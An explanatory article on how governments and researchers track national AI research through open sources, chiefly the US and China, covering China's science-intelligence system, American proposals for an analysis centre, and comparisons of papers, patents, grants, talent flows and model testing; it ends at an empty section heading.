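# Open-source monitoring of national AI research and its use in diplomacy

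## What is open-source monitoring of national AI research, and who does it?

Open-source monitoring of national AI research means continuously tracking a country's work on artificial intelligence (AI) through publicly available information. This includes scientific papers, patents, research grants, scientists' careers, government tenders, published AI models and satellite images of computing sites. Ministries, intelligence agencies, universities, research institutes and private companies all do this work. When analysts use this information to answer a decision-maker's question, the result is open-source intelligence (OSINT).

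The best-documented case is the United States and China monitoring each other's research. China has run a state system for following foreign science since the 1950s. The United States has many offices that each do a little of this work but no central one, and American specialists have spent years proposing ways to fix this.

### What the term covers

"Open source" here means only that the public can access the information. It is unrelated to open-source software, which is code that anyone may reuse and alter.

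Open-source monitors read what others have published or left in plain view, while spies obtain what the owner is trying to keep secret, by recruiting an insider or breaking into a network. The boundary is less clear in practice. William Hannas once managed the CIA's open-source work on Chinese science and now works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group founded in 2019. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (2023), his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, he sorted China's ways of obtaining foreign technology into legal, illegal and "extralegal" ones. He listed patent mining as legal, computer intrusion as illegal, and "document acquisition facilities" as extralegal, among activities whose legality nobody has checked. Yet in CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's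 Spy Tactics* he called the gathering of open-source material arguably the most benign part of China's effort. The two judgements are consistent if he objects to what happens to the documents afterwards, since reading a published paper harms nobody. Governments whose research is monitored may still see the monitoring as a hostile act.

Monitoring also differs from evaluating a single model, which means testing an AI system and reporting what it can do. Someone monitoring a country's AI research wants to know who built the system, who paid for it, what hardware it was built on, and what the same people are likely to try next. Their records can include test results.

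*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) draws a further distinction within the field, defining monitoring proper as "observation without expectation". For example, an analyst might count how many AI papers each Chinese institute publishes every year to learn who is active, with no particular event in mind. If an institute climbed forty places in the ranking, that would be news because nobody was looking for it.

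In indications and warning, the analyst names an event in advance, such as the launch of a serious Chinese programme to build general AI (software that works on its own in situations new to it). She lists the signs she would expect to see before it, then checks incoming material against the list. The list that Hannas and colleagues drew up includes known specialists gathering in one place, new concentrations of computing power, and the disappearance of an important researcher or line of research. An analyst using this list would look more closely when a researcher stops publishing, a change that would appear in a yearly count of papers only as a small decline.

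Warning lists work best for well-defined events, and they exist for weapons of mass destruction. For general AI, Hannas and colleagues found no agreed goal and no precedent from which to derive the steps toward it. They therefore place their project, a pilot "watchboard" that checks incoming data against such lists, somewhere between the two practices.

The findings can reach another state through three kinds of talks. In Track 1 dialogue, officials speak for their governments. Track 1.5 brings officials together with outside experts, and Track 2 involves outside experts only. An official may know more from secret sources than she can reveal, and a published paper lets her make the point without exposing them. Outside experts at a Track 2 meeting usually have only the public record. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, argues in *Intelligence in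 an Age of Data-Driven Competition* that open data could let Washington support its accusations against China and Russia in public while protecting its sources. Hannas and colleagues also list, among their reasons for monitoring, the chance to find subjects on which the United States and China could work together, including AI safety.

### China's system

China set up its science and technology intelligence (STI) system as part of a twelve-year plan for science and technology, which the State Council adopted in 1956. One of the plan's aims was a national institute for technical information, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the same year. It is now the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) and belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology.

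China's system grew from one institute into a network after a national conference in 1958, as every ministry set up its own centres, according to the Hungarian survey *A tudományos és műszaki tájékoztatás jelenlegi helyzete és jövő kilátásai Kínában* ("The present state and future prospects of scientific and technical information in China"). The statutes on which the system rests also date from 1958, according to CSET's study *China's STI Operations* (2021). This is why some accounts say the system began in 1956 and others say 1958. By 1986 ISTIC was at the core of a network with 33 institutes under the ministries and commissions of the State Council, according to a white paper by China's science commission. The white paper's chapter on information systems appeared in Japanese translation as *Scientific and Technological Information Activity in China*.

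From the start, ISTIC's remit was to acquire foreign and domestic literature, supply information from it to users, and develop new methods and tools for doing so. In 2000 the institute joined the Academy's library and other partners in a National Science and Technology Library, which offers technical literature online. In *科技自立自强背景下的科技支撑人才需求分析*, an analysis of demand for science-support staff, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined ISTIC's recent job advertisements alongside Shanghai's list of scarce occupations. They found four kinds of work: research on science strategy, data management, services to innovators, and quality control of innovation.

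ISTIC is only one part of the system. CSET describes separate but interlocking organisations at every level of government, with more than a dozen professional journals and close attention to what their "customers" want. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) describes science diplomats at Chinese embassies and consulates in 52 countries, who follow breakthroughs in the host country and look for investments that Chinese firms could make. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), an analysis for the security company Recorded Future, found that private companies, state-owned enterprises, research organisations and universities provide the People's Liberation Army with open-source intelligence.

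Hannas and colleagues argue that the Chinese network works "less as an early-warning system and more as a siphon for transfer opportunities". On this account, a Chinese STI officer looks for what foreigners have that a Chinese laboratory could use, then sends the laboratory a document, a contact or a proposal to buy, whereas an early-warning analyst alerts her government to what a rival may soon be able to do. The network's history lends this account some support, since CSET credits the network with helping China develop nuclear and other strategic weapons.

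"Siphon" is still too narrow a description. Dewey Murdick, speaking as CSET's director, told the US Senate Intelligence Committee that the apparatus also keeps China from being surprised by other countries' innovations, according to a news report reproduced by CSET. This is a form of early warning. Chinese specialists describe the work in yet another way. *关于新时代我国科技情报工作发展的思考*, a journal article on the future of STI work in China, calls for firmer theory, methods and data, for research on science policy and on the reform of scientific institutions, for large-scale data analysis of science, and for better evaluation. Its abstract does not mention acquiring foreign technology. Proposals for a profession are weak evidence of its daily work, and an author writing for publication has reason to omit sensitive parts. But the proposals do resemble the jobs advertised by ISTIC, the lead institute,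 and much of its current work may well consist of advising China's own government on how to run Chinese science.

Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *qingbao* covers both "intelligence" and "information", which CSET suggests may help explain why Chinese officials take open sources so seriously. English writers have to choose between the two. ISTIC's official English name uses "Information", while American analysts of the same system usually write "intelligence". Readers who see only one of these words will wrongly picture either a library service or a spy agency.

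### How large is it?

CSET authors have published two figures for the system's staff. *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, a policy memo by Chhabra, Hannas, Murdick and colleagues, gives more than 60,000 "open-source collectors and analysts", a number Murdick also used before the Senate committee. *China's STI Operations* gives some 100,000 "S&T intelligence workers", which includes field operatives as well as collectors and analysts.

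The wording probably explains the gap, since both numbers can be right if the system has around 40,000 field operatives. This is an inference from the two descriptions, and CSET does not give this explanation. Later accounts omit the qualification. Hannas told the House subcommittee of more than 100,000 "professionals", and said in The Washington Times (2023) that the number rests on China's own admission. *Establishing an Independent Open Source Agency Without Security Clearances*, an American opinion article in The Cipher Brief, calls all 100,000 "open source analysts".

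An official Chinese count provides a rough check on CSET's figures. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *State-Owned Research and Development Institutions and Information and Literature Institutions*, in the yearbook for 2000, lists 410 institutions for scientific and technical information and literature, with 22,830 employees. The table is some twenty years older than CSET's figures and covers only dedicated state institutions, so it would miss people who do similar work in companies or embassies. Still, for the total to reach 60,000, the system must have grown to more than two and a half times that size, or CSET must be counting a much wider group of people, so "tens of thousands" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

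The comparison with the United States is vaguer still. Hannas and colleagues write that the Chinese network outstrips American efforts by two or three orders of magnitude. If they mean staff, and the Chinese staff is 100,000, the American equivalent would be between 100 and 1,000 people, which sounds more like an impression than a count. They are also campaigning for an American counterpart, and a large Chinese number helps their case. Whatever the number, China has a standing, nationwide system for this purpose and the United States does not.

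### Why no American agency does the job

During the Cold War, the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service followed foreign media and publications for the whole government. It later became the Open Source Center and then the Open Source Enterprise. SCSP reports that over this period the service collected less material and analysts used less of it. Clumsy platforms and strict security rules worsened the decline. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence failures over weapons of mass destruction concluded that no body in the intelligence community gathered the world's open information and passed it to analysts.

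Chhabra and colleagues first blame incentives. Intelligence agencies give priority to secret collection, which distinguishes them from other organizations, and treat open sources as an "enabler" that helps to direct the secret work. Funding reflects the same priorities. When the agencies do study foreign technology, they concentrate on military matters. Title 50, the part of the US Code that governs intelligence, also makes it hard for them to share their findings with outsiders and to compare foreign capabilities with American ones. The difficulty of making comparisons is a serious handicap for AI, because judging how far behind another country is requires assessing both countries.

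When Hannas and colleagues proposed a monitoring system to officials, the officials agreed in principle, but the discussion stalled over where to put it. No intelligence agency was suited to own it, nobody wanted to create or fund a new organisation, and joint task forces fall apart within months. Sharing the results with American companies, which might use them most, was also a problem. The government has long refused to share foreign intelligence with private firms, partly because it sees no fair way to divide the benefit among them.

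Most of these explanations come from people who want a new institution, and several of them used to work in the old ones. Hannas accepts a share of the blame for the intelligence community's failure. But the 2005 commission, which had no stake in CSET's proposals, found the same gap. SCSP adds that current security practices keep many qualified candidates who have lived in China out of intelligence work, even though these candidates are often the best able to read the sources.

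### The proposals

CSET has proposed a National Science and Technology Analysis Center. Chhabra and colleagues would make it an independent body like the National Science Foundation, outside the intelligence community and free of the limits in Title 50. It would use open sources to advise on matters including where to invest research money, which international partnerships to seek and where technology is leaking abroad. Murdick told the senators that it would need hundreds of analysts, half of them around Washington and the rest near centres of innovation elsewhere in the country. If Congress will not place the Center outside the intelligence community, Hannas proposes a separate unit directly under the Director of National Intelligence. He also wants the Center to help block foreign threats. This is in tension with the earlier memo's promotion of international collaboration, because foreign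 scientists would have reason to be wary of an office that did both.

Others agree about the problem but disagree about what kind of institution should address it. SCSP wants two new bodies, an open-source entity and a National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center. The open-source entity would have a voice inside the intelligence community and employ staff both with and without security clearances. The Cipher Brief's article favors more separation from the intelligence community than CSET does. It argues for an independent agency whose staff have no clearances, because a culture designed to protect secrets cannot cope with large volumes of public data.

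*Mind the Gap* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a narrower proposal. It calls for a new office to compare American technology with that of rivals over the long term, modeled on the Office of Net Assessment, which the Pentagon created in 1973 to make such comparisons of military strength. CNAS argues that the Pentagon's office looked at technology mainly for its effect on the armed forces, and it names semiconductors, 5G telephone networks and biotechnology as cases in which Washington lacked long-term analysis. Senator Mark Warner made a similar point about 5G at the hearing where Murdick spoke, saying that policymakers became alert to the issue only when the Chinese company Huawei already dominated the market. The new office would be designed to compare the United States and China, which intelligence agencies find very hard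 to do.

*America Needs a "China Tech Power Report"* (Kakutani, 2025), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls on Congress to order the Defense and Commerce Departments to publish a yearly report on Chinese technology, like the Pentagon's existing report on Chinese military power. The proposal would leave existing offices unchanged. The departments would draw on open sources and declassified intelligence and could add a secret annex. For each technology, they would name the main Chinese companies, universities and state bodies, judge which country is ahead, and assess links to the military. They would also estimate how many advanced chips China can make and how many it has smuggled in or stockpiled.

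He argues that Americans are debating export controls without a shared set of facts. He points out that some former officials put the number of banned Nvidia chips smuggled into China at 25,000, while think-tank estimates run from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. A public government report might be wrong, but it would give everyone the same figure to dispute. Beijing could dispute it too, whereas it would never see an internal assessment.

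### Official bodies in 2025 and elsewhere

The American government has released its findings piecemeal. In June 2025, as Kakutani recounts, a senior Commerce Department official said that export controls had limited Huawei to producing 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. The same month, the government stated that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence services. Neither statement was part of a regular series, so outsiders cannot track the numbers from year to year.

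In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, the model for the CNAS proposal, and asked for a plan to rebuild it. In June the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess foreign AI systems, their adoption and the state of international competition in AI. The centre's formal remit covers part of what CSET wanted, but it grew out of a body for testing models, and such tests do not track researchers' moves between laboratories.

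Other countries tend to give the work to science ministries, and Chhabra and colleagues describe these ministries' services as similar to China's but smaller. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, part of the education and science ministry, publishes yearly indicators comparing Japanese research with that of the United States, China and several European countries. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre started AI Watch in 2018 mainly to cover AI in Europe, though its staff have also mapped companies and institutes active in AI around the world. Both bodies serve people who plan research at home, and they study foreign countries mainly for comparison.

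## What do papers, patents, grants and careers reveal about a country's AI research?

Most comparisons of national AI research start with scientific papers, because a paper lists its authors, their employers, the date and the earlier work it draws on. Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, citations and co-authorships. Grants, patents and careers also leave public records, which show research at other stages. A funder announces a grant before the work starts, and a company applies for a patent once it thinks it has something worth protecting.

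### How analysts count papers

To work out a country's share of AI research, an analyst has to decide which papers are about AI, which country to credit for each one, and whether widely cited papers should count for more. Each decision can change which country ranks first.

The simplest way to find AI papers is to search titles and abstracts for words such as "neural network". In a guide to its own methods, CSET warns that such keyword lists are hard to maintain, update and replicate. It instead uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise papers about AI. Other analysts rely on the topic labels that come with a database. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 245 million research outputs, and counted only papers labelled "AI" or "machine learning". This excluded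 papers on computer vision or language processing that had neither label, so Hung's count leaves out some work that most people would call AI.

Two publications by Digital Science, the company behind the research database Dimensions, show how much publication counts depend on the definition of AI research. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a report in which the company's chief executive, Daniel Hook, counted 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence* used the same database and found nearly 60,000 from China alone in 2023, but its definition also included computational biology, computational chemistry, numerical mathematics and computational psychology.

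Most large catalogues hold mainly English-language work. CSET built its own collection by combining five of these catalogues with China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a major database of Chinese-language research, so its totals can differ from counts based on the mainly English sources alone.

Analysts then assign each paper to a country by its authors' employers, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. Joint papers are harder to assign. Suppose that of ten papers, four have only American authors, three have only Chinese authors, and three have one American and three Chinese authors each.

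- Full counting gives every country with an author on a paper one whole credit. The United States gets 4 + 3 = 7 and China gets 3 + 3 = 6.
- Fractional counting gives each paper one credit, which its authors share equally. The United States gets 4 + (3 × ¼) = 4.75 and China gets 3 + (3 × ¾) = 5.25.

The order flips, although the papers are the same. It flips back if the analyst divides each joint paper equally between the two countries instead of among the four authors, which puts America ahead by 5.5 to 4.5.

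CSET uses full counting because outsiders cannot see how much each author contributed. Hung uses fractional counting by author, which avoids counting a paper twice but assumes that all its authors contributed equally. Full counting better measures how many papers a country contributed to, but fractional counting seems better for judging how much research a rival could do alone.

Analysts use citations to try to separate important papers from routine ones. They usually call a paper "highly cited" if it ranks in the top 10% or top 5% of its field, and the choice of threshold matters here too. Using the top 10%, CSET found that China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers in 2016. In an earlier comparison that used the top 5% and a different way of finding AI papers, CSET found that the two countries drew level only in 2019.

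Papers with foreign co-authors also tend to get more citations. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, CSET found that 33% of China's international papers were highly cited, against 10% of its purely domestic ones. This doesn't prove that foreign partners improve Chinese research, because good scientists attract foreign partners more easily and a joint paper starts with readers in two countries.

### Who comes first?

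Hung tracked eleven countries and the European Union over 25 years. China's share of the world's AI papers rose from 4.90% in 2000 to 35.91% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.56% to 12.01% and the EU's from 29.53% to 12.40%. India's share rose from 1.13% to 9.84%. These are shares of a growing total, so a falling share does not mean American researchers publish less than they used to. The 2025 figures are provisional because catalogues add some papers late.

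China's share drops from 28.66% in 2010 to 17.02% in 2015 before it recovers. Hung writes of continued growth and does not explain the fall. Other countries may have expanded faster in those years, but a change in what the catalogue covered could also have caused the dip. An analyst who started the comparison in 2010 would report that China had gained seven percentage points in fifteen years, rather than 31 points in twenty-five.

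By Hung's count, China also had about 48% of high-impact papers in 2025, while the United States and the EU each had 13% to 14%. Hung's figures for average citations are harder to accept. The American average falls from about 70 citations per paper in 2000 to about 15 in 2025. Some fall is to be expected, because recent papers have had less time to collect citations, but the Chinese average rises to about 38 over the same period. It is hard to see how papers from 2025 could have collected that many so soon, so the claim that China now leads on citations per paper needs better evidence.

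Hung also tested whether one country's past share of papers helps predict another's next share, using China, the United States, the EU and India. This bears on whether China and the United States respond to each other. Two of the twelve pairings passed the usual threshold for statistical significance: the American share helped predict China's, and the EU's helped predict America's. With twelve tests, one false positive would not be surprising. Hung rightly calls the explanations speculative.

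Hook's findings on the volume of AI papers are similar to Hung's. According to Ellis, China published as many AI papers in 2024 as the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined, and drew more than 40% of citations worldwide. Digital Science, which published Hook's report, sells research data and benefits from publicity for such findings, but Hung's figures for 2025, from a different database, put China's share of papers at 35.91%, against 27.15% for the same three combined.

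Draux's yearly figures look safer to rely on than the totals for roughly a decade, which would reverse the result. Under Draux's broader definition, those totals are 772,000 American papers (30% of the world total) and 465,000 Chinese ones (18%). The American total is hard to believe because, even spread over twelve years, it comes to about 64,000 papers a year. That is more than China published in 2023, when Draux's yearly figures put the United States third, behind China and the EU.

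The choice of method can change which country ranks first. CSET compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) for the same years and the same citation threshold, and the two groups disagreed about which country led in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They had used different databases, found papers in different ways, divided credit differently and calculated the citation threshold over different sets of papers.

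| Who counted | Data | What they counted | Who came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hung | OpenAlex, 2025 | Papers labelled AI or machine learning, with credit shared among authors | China, by three to one over the United States |
| Hook, summarised by Ellis | Dimensions, 2024 | AI publications | China, level with the US, UK and EU combined |
| Draux | Dimensions, 2023 | AI and several computational sciences | China, then the EU, then the United States |
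| CSET | Six merged sources, 2018–2022 | Highly cited papers, with full credit to each country | China in AI overall; the United States in machine learning and language processing |
| ASPI, as reported by CSET | Web of Science, 2018–2022 | Highly cited papers found by keyword, with credit shared among authors | China in machine learning; about level in language processing |

China leads in the number of AI papers under all of these changes. Its lead in the best papers depends on the subfield and the rules. Neither result shows who builds the better systems. CSET cautions that papers are a poor guide wherever companies or armed forces dominate, because they publish less. Hung gives the same reason for part of the American decline, citing research by Jurowetzki and colleagues on AI scientists moving from universities to technology companies. Scientists who make this move and stop publishing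 are no longer in the American count, even though they still do research in America.

### Who works with whom, and on what?

Joint papers show which countries' researchers work together, but raw totals mostly reflect size. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians, about 5% of Italy's international collaborations, and only 52 with Tunisians, but those made up almost 15% of Tunisia's. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) gives this example and then corrects for size.

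They took almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, along with 1.2 million other papers that cited them up to 2023. For each year they drew one network of countries linked by joint papers and another of countries linked by citations. They then generated 500 random versions of each yearly network. In the random versions each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total volume of joint papers or citations, but who paired with whom was left to chance. Each real link got a score:

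z = (observed strength − average strength in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A score above 2 means two countries work together much more than their overall activity would predict, and a negative score means they work together less than it would predict.

American and Chinese researchers have written more joint AI papers than any other pair since 2008. The number kept rising through 2021, but more slowly than the expected number. Relative to expected levels, the two countries have been moving apart since the 2000s, both in writing papers together and in citing each other. Hook's report that China is America's top collaborator in AI is therefore consistent with the growing distance that Gallo and colleagues report.

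The network study also shows a lead for the United States that the paper counts do not. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The trend is more favourable to China. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, but India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. Gallo and colleagues got much the same results with two other randomisation methods, though in one of them Australia moved closer to both powers rather than only to China.

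The random networks take no account of distance, language or politics, so a low score does not explain why two countries work together less than expected. The China Initiative cannot have started the drift, which began long before the US government launched the programme in 2018 and started investigating Chinese researchers at American institutions. The study's AI papers end in 2021, so it does not cover what happened afterwards.

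More recent evidence comes from a small sample at one conference. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight reported for WIRED on one of the field's main annual meetings, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to go through the papers. He found that 141 papers (2.7%) involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024, a change too small to mean much. He also found Llama, the American company Meta's family of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), in 106 Chinese papers, a kind of dependence that co-authorship records don't capture.

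Knight's 3% and the 28% that CSET gives for 2021 have different denominators. Knight divided by all papers at the conference, including those with no American or Chinese author, while CSET divided by highly cited papers with an American author. For highly cited papers with a Chinese author, CSET's figure was about 17%. Both CSET percentages count the same joint papers, so they imply that China had roughly 1.6 times as many highly cited AI papers as the United States that year. In 2019 the share was 24% for both countries, which fits CSET's finding of parity.

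The same records can show what each country's researchers study. CSET grouped papers that cite each other into clusters, which often correspond to topics, and then looked for clusters with a disproportionate share of each country's best work. China stood out in general computer vision and in AI for surveillance and industry. The United States stood out in deep-learning algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, and in AI ethics and safety.

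This is a useful start for anyone interested in safety, but it is dated because the data stop in 2019, before most current safety research existed. A disproportionate share is also a relative measure, so it doesn't show how many Chinese researchers work on safety. Grouping ethics with safety may put a paper on biased hiring software in the same category as one on keeping a powerful model under control. A newer map that separated the two, combined with co-authorship records, could help an organiser of talks find suitable counterparts.

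### The Country Activity Tracker and patents

The Country Activity Tracker shows several of these measures on one public dashboard. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) developed it with CSET's analysts. It draws on more than 270 million scholarly articles, filings at 52 patent offices and records of private investment, according to ETO's *Keeping up with AI around the world*. Users can compare two countries' papers, patents and start-up funding over time in a subfield such as computer vision.

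ETO's *Documentation* lists several gaps in its data. The papers come mainly from English-language sources, and many Chinese papers are missing. The software sometimes links a paper to the wrong country or to none. Data for recent years are always incomplete, especially for patents. The investment figures cover privately held companies such as start-ups and exclude all listed companies, so they omit what Google or Microsoft invests in AI, which is a major gap when comparing national AI effort.

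Figures for cross-border investment can also overstate how much a country's investors contributed. Investors rarely disclose how much each of them put into a deal, so the tracker uses full counting and credits a country with the entire value of every deal that included at least one of its investors. A Singaporean fund that contributes a small part of a $100 million round adds $100 million to Singapore's total.

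The tracker counts patent families rather than individual patent documents. A family is the set of documents, often in several countries, that cover the same invention, so each invention is counted only once. ETO assigns each family to the country where the applicant first filed, which is usually a fair proxy for where the inventor works. However, if a Chinese laboratory filed first in the United States, its patent family would count as American.

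A patent application shows that somebody claims to have invented something. A granted patent shows that an examiner accepted the claim as new, and citations in later patents suggest that other inventors found the work relevant to theirs. Most patent offices publish an application about eighteen months after filing and take longer to grant a patent. Citations take longer still, so application counts are available first but are the weakest evidence of quality.

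Headlines about Chinese patents tend to use large totals. Ellis reports that patent filings and company papers put China ahead of the United States "tenfold in some indicators", and presents this as proof that China can turn research into innovation, but filings alone don't prove that. Fore (2025), in *Move over Harvard and MIT*, reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing produces more AI patents than America's best-known universities. An analyst would want to know how many of these patents other inventors cite before treating either claim as evidence of a technical lead.

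Patents are more informative when read alongside papers. A patent that cites a scientific paper links research to a possible product. Hung describes a study by Gao and colleagues which found that AI papers cited in patents also had more influence on other scientists. Following those citations would help an analyst see which parts of a country's published research its companies are trying to use.

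### Grants

Public grant records allow only crude comparisons between countries, but they should be the best early evidence of what a government wants, because they name the recipient and the topic years before any results appear. Draux counted publicly recorded AI grants from 2012 to 2020, using the same broad definition of AI. Annual grants rose from 10,210 to 11,467 in the United States, from 4,267 to 7,345 in China and from 3,755 to 6,465 in Japan. Brazil, which seldom appears in discussions of AI competition, ranked seventh with more than 1,200 a year.

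The United States kept its lead but grew by only 12%, while China and Japan each grew by 72%. AI funding worldwide rose by 58.3%, only slightly more than the 55.8% rise in research funding as a whole. This suggests that much of the apparent surge in AI grants reflected growth in research funding overall.

All of these figures count grants regardless of size, so a small travel award counts as much as a ten-year laboratory programme. Countries also differ in how much grant data they publish, and counts of public grants leave out what companies spend on their own research. The series also ends before the boom in large language models. Analysts can probably learn more from individual grants, which can show that a particular agency has started funding a particular line of work, than from ranking countries by their totals.

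### Where researchers train and where they go

Paper counts reflect where researchers work today, while career studies look at where they came from and whether they are likely to stay. The most pessimistic recent study for the United States is *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024) by NSDPI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia. To exclude weaker research, it covers only people who had published in one of fifteen top AI venues. The share of these researchers who had trained in the United States was about 30% until 2016 and has been below 20% since 2020. The share who stay in the United States after training has fallen since 2009. Among the 36 leading countries, only China trained a growing share at home.

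A month later, the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) concluded more optimistically that the United States still produced a larger share of top AI researchers, although the number of graduates in AI-related subjects was growing faster in China. Part of the disagreement is about levels versus trends, since a country can be ahead while losing ground. "Top researcher" also has no fixed meaning, and publishing once in any of fifteen venues is a lower bar than many people would set.

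*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) began with a sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS in 2019 and used the country of each author's first degree as a rough sign of origin. Exactly 100 of them had studied in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

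That finding is compatible with the Virginia study because the two studies covered different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who had already settled in the United States by 2019. The Virginia team compared successive years, so its figures also reflect younger people who left after their studies and the growing number who trained in China and never came. Sheehan and Zhuang also see weakness in the supply of newcomers. American institutions employed 59% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 42% in 2022, while Chinese institutions' share rose from 11% to 28%.

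The small number of departures can also mislead, because a retention rate counts each person as one in a hundred, whatever they go on to do. One of the ten who went back, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

By 2025, half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to figures from The Economist cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Sheehan and Zhuang put the share at nearly half in 2022, so most of the rise seems to have come by then. KrASIA reported that submissions to the conference rose 38% in 2025, so publishing there may no longer identify the same kind of elite.

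Even the number of AI researchers in China is uncertain. Hook counted 30,000 active researchers. Zhang (2025), in *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*, reported a figure of 52,000 from another study released the same month, including 3,453 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 992 at the technology company Tencent. The two studies most likely differ so much because they used different rules about who counts as an AI researcher.

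Analysts can also study the staff of a single company. After DeepSeek surprised American investors in January 2025, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 researchers named on its first five papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They used OpenAlex, which records the employers listed on each researcher's publications, and found employers for 201. Of these, 111 had only worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had some American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year. The American employers include a children's hospital and a fuel-cell company, so some of these records may belong to other people with the same names.

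They also dispute the popular story that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for everyone credited in the report on OpenAI's o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's whole list, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249.

In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known employers, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, almost the same proportion as a year earlier. The median number of citations had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other scientists were citing DeepSeek's own papers, so the rise is weak evidence that the company had hired more accomplished people. Eighty authors had held an American affiliation at some point, and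 most of them were now in China.

Zegart and Johnston read this as a failure of American retention, but their sample undermines the argument. Anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek is likely to be working in China. A Chinese researcher who trained at Stanford and stayed at Google would almost never appear on the list, so it cannot show how many such people the United States keeps. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample can show this, and most of the Chinese researchers in it who trained in the United States stayed there.

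The argument about home-grown talent is stronger. More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had no recorded affiliation outside China. The true share may be higher, because the update has no known employer for 85 of the 356 authors, and many of them probably came to DeepSeek straight from Chinese universities. In the first study, the authors without such records had published very little, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior staff.

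## What do released models, computing sites, tenders and official plans reveal?

Papers become a weaker guide to a country's AI research as the leading work moves from universities to companies, which publish less. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to companies, up from 60% a year earlier.

The Beijing company Z.ai is a good example of the move. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026 Z.ai became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. Counting Tsinghua's papers would now miss much of these researchers' work, but outsiders can download Z.ai's models and look up its revenue, which was $105 million in 2025.

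Analysts therefore supplement papers and patents with other evidence. Released models show what a laboratory can build, and computing sites suggest how much hardware it has. Tenders show what an army or ministry is trying to buy, while official plans set out what a government hopes will happen.

### How outsiders test a model

Most American companies keep their best models closed, so outsiders can only query those models through services the companies control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends.

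CAISI then checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. The check matters because a badly configured model looks less capable than it is. On mathematics tests, for example, CAISI found that scores were 5–10% lower without a set of instructions that Z.ai supplies.

The testers next gave the model several benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known scoring methods. Some are public, so a developer may have trained its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. CAISI also uses PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language.

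Averaging the percentages would treat an easy test and a hard one alike. CAISI instead borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

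To express the gap in months, an analyst finds when the leading American models reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI put the DeepSeek model eight months behind.

This measurement of the past doesn't mean that DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5 in eight months, because the next improvement may be harder or easier to copy than the last.

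### How large is the gap?

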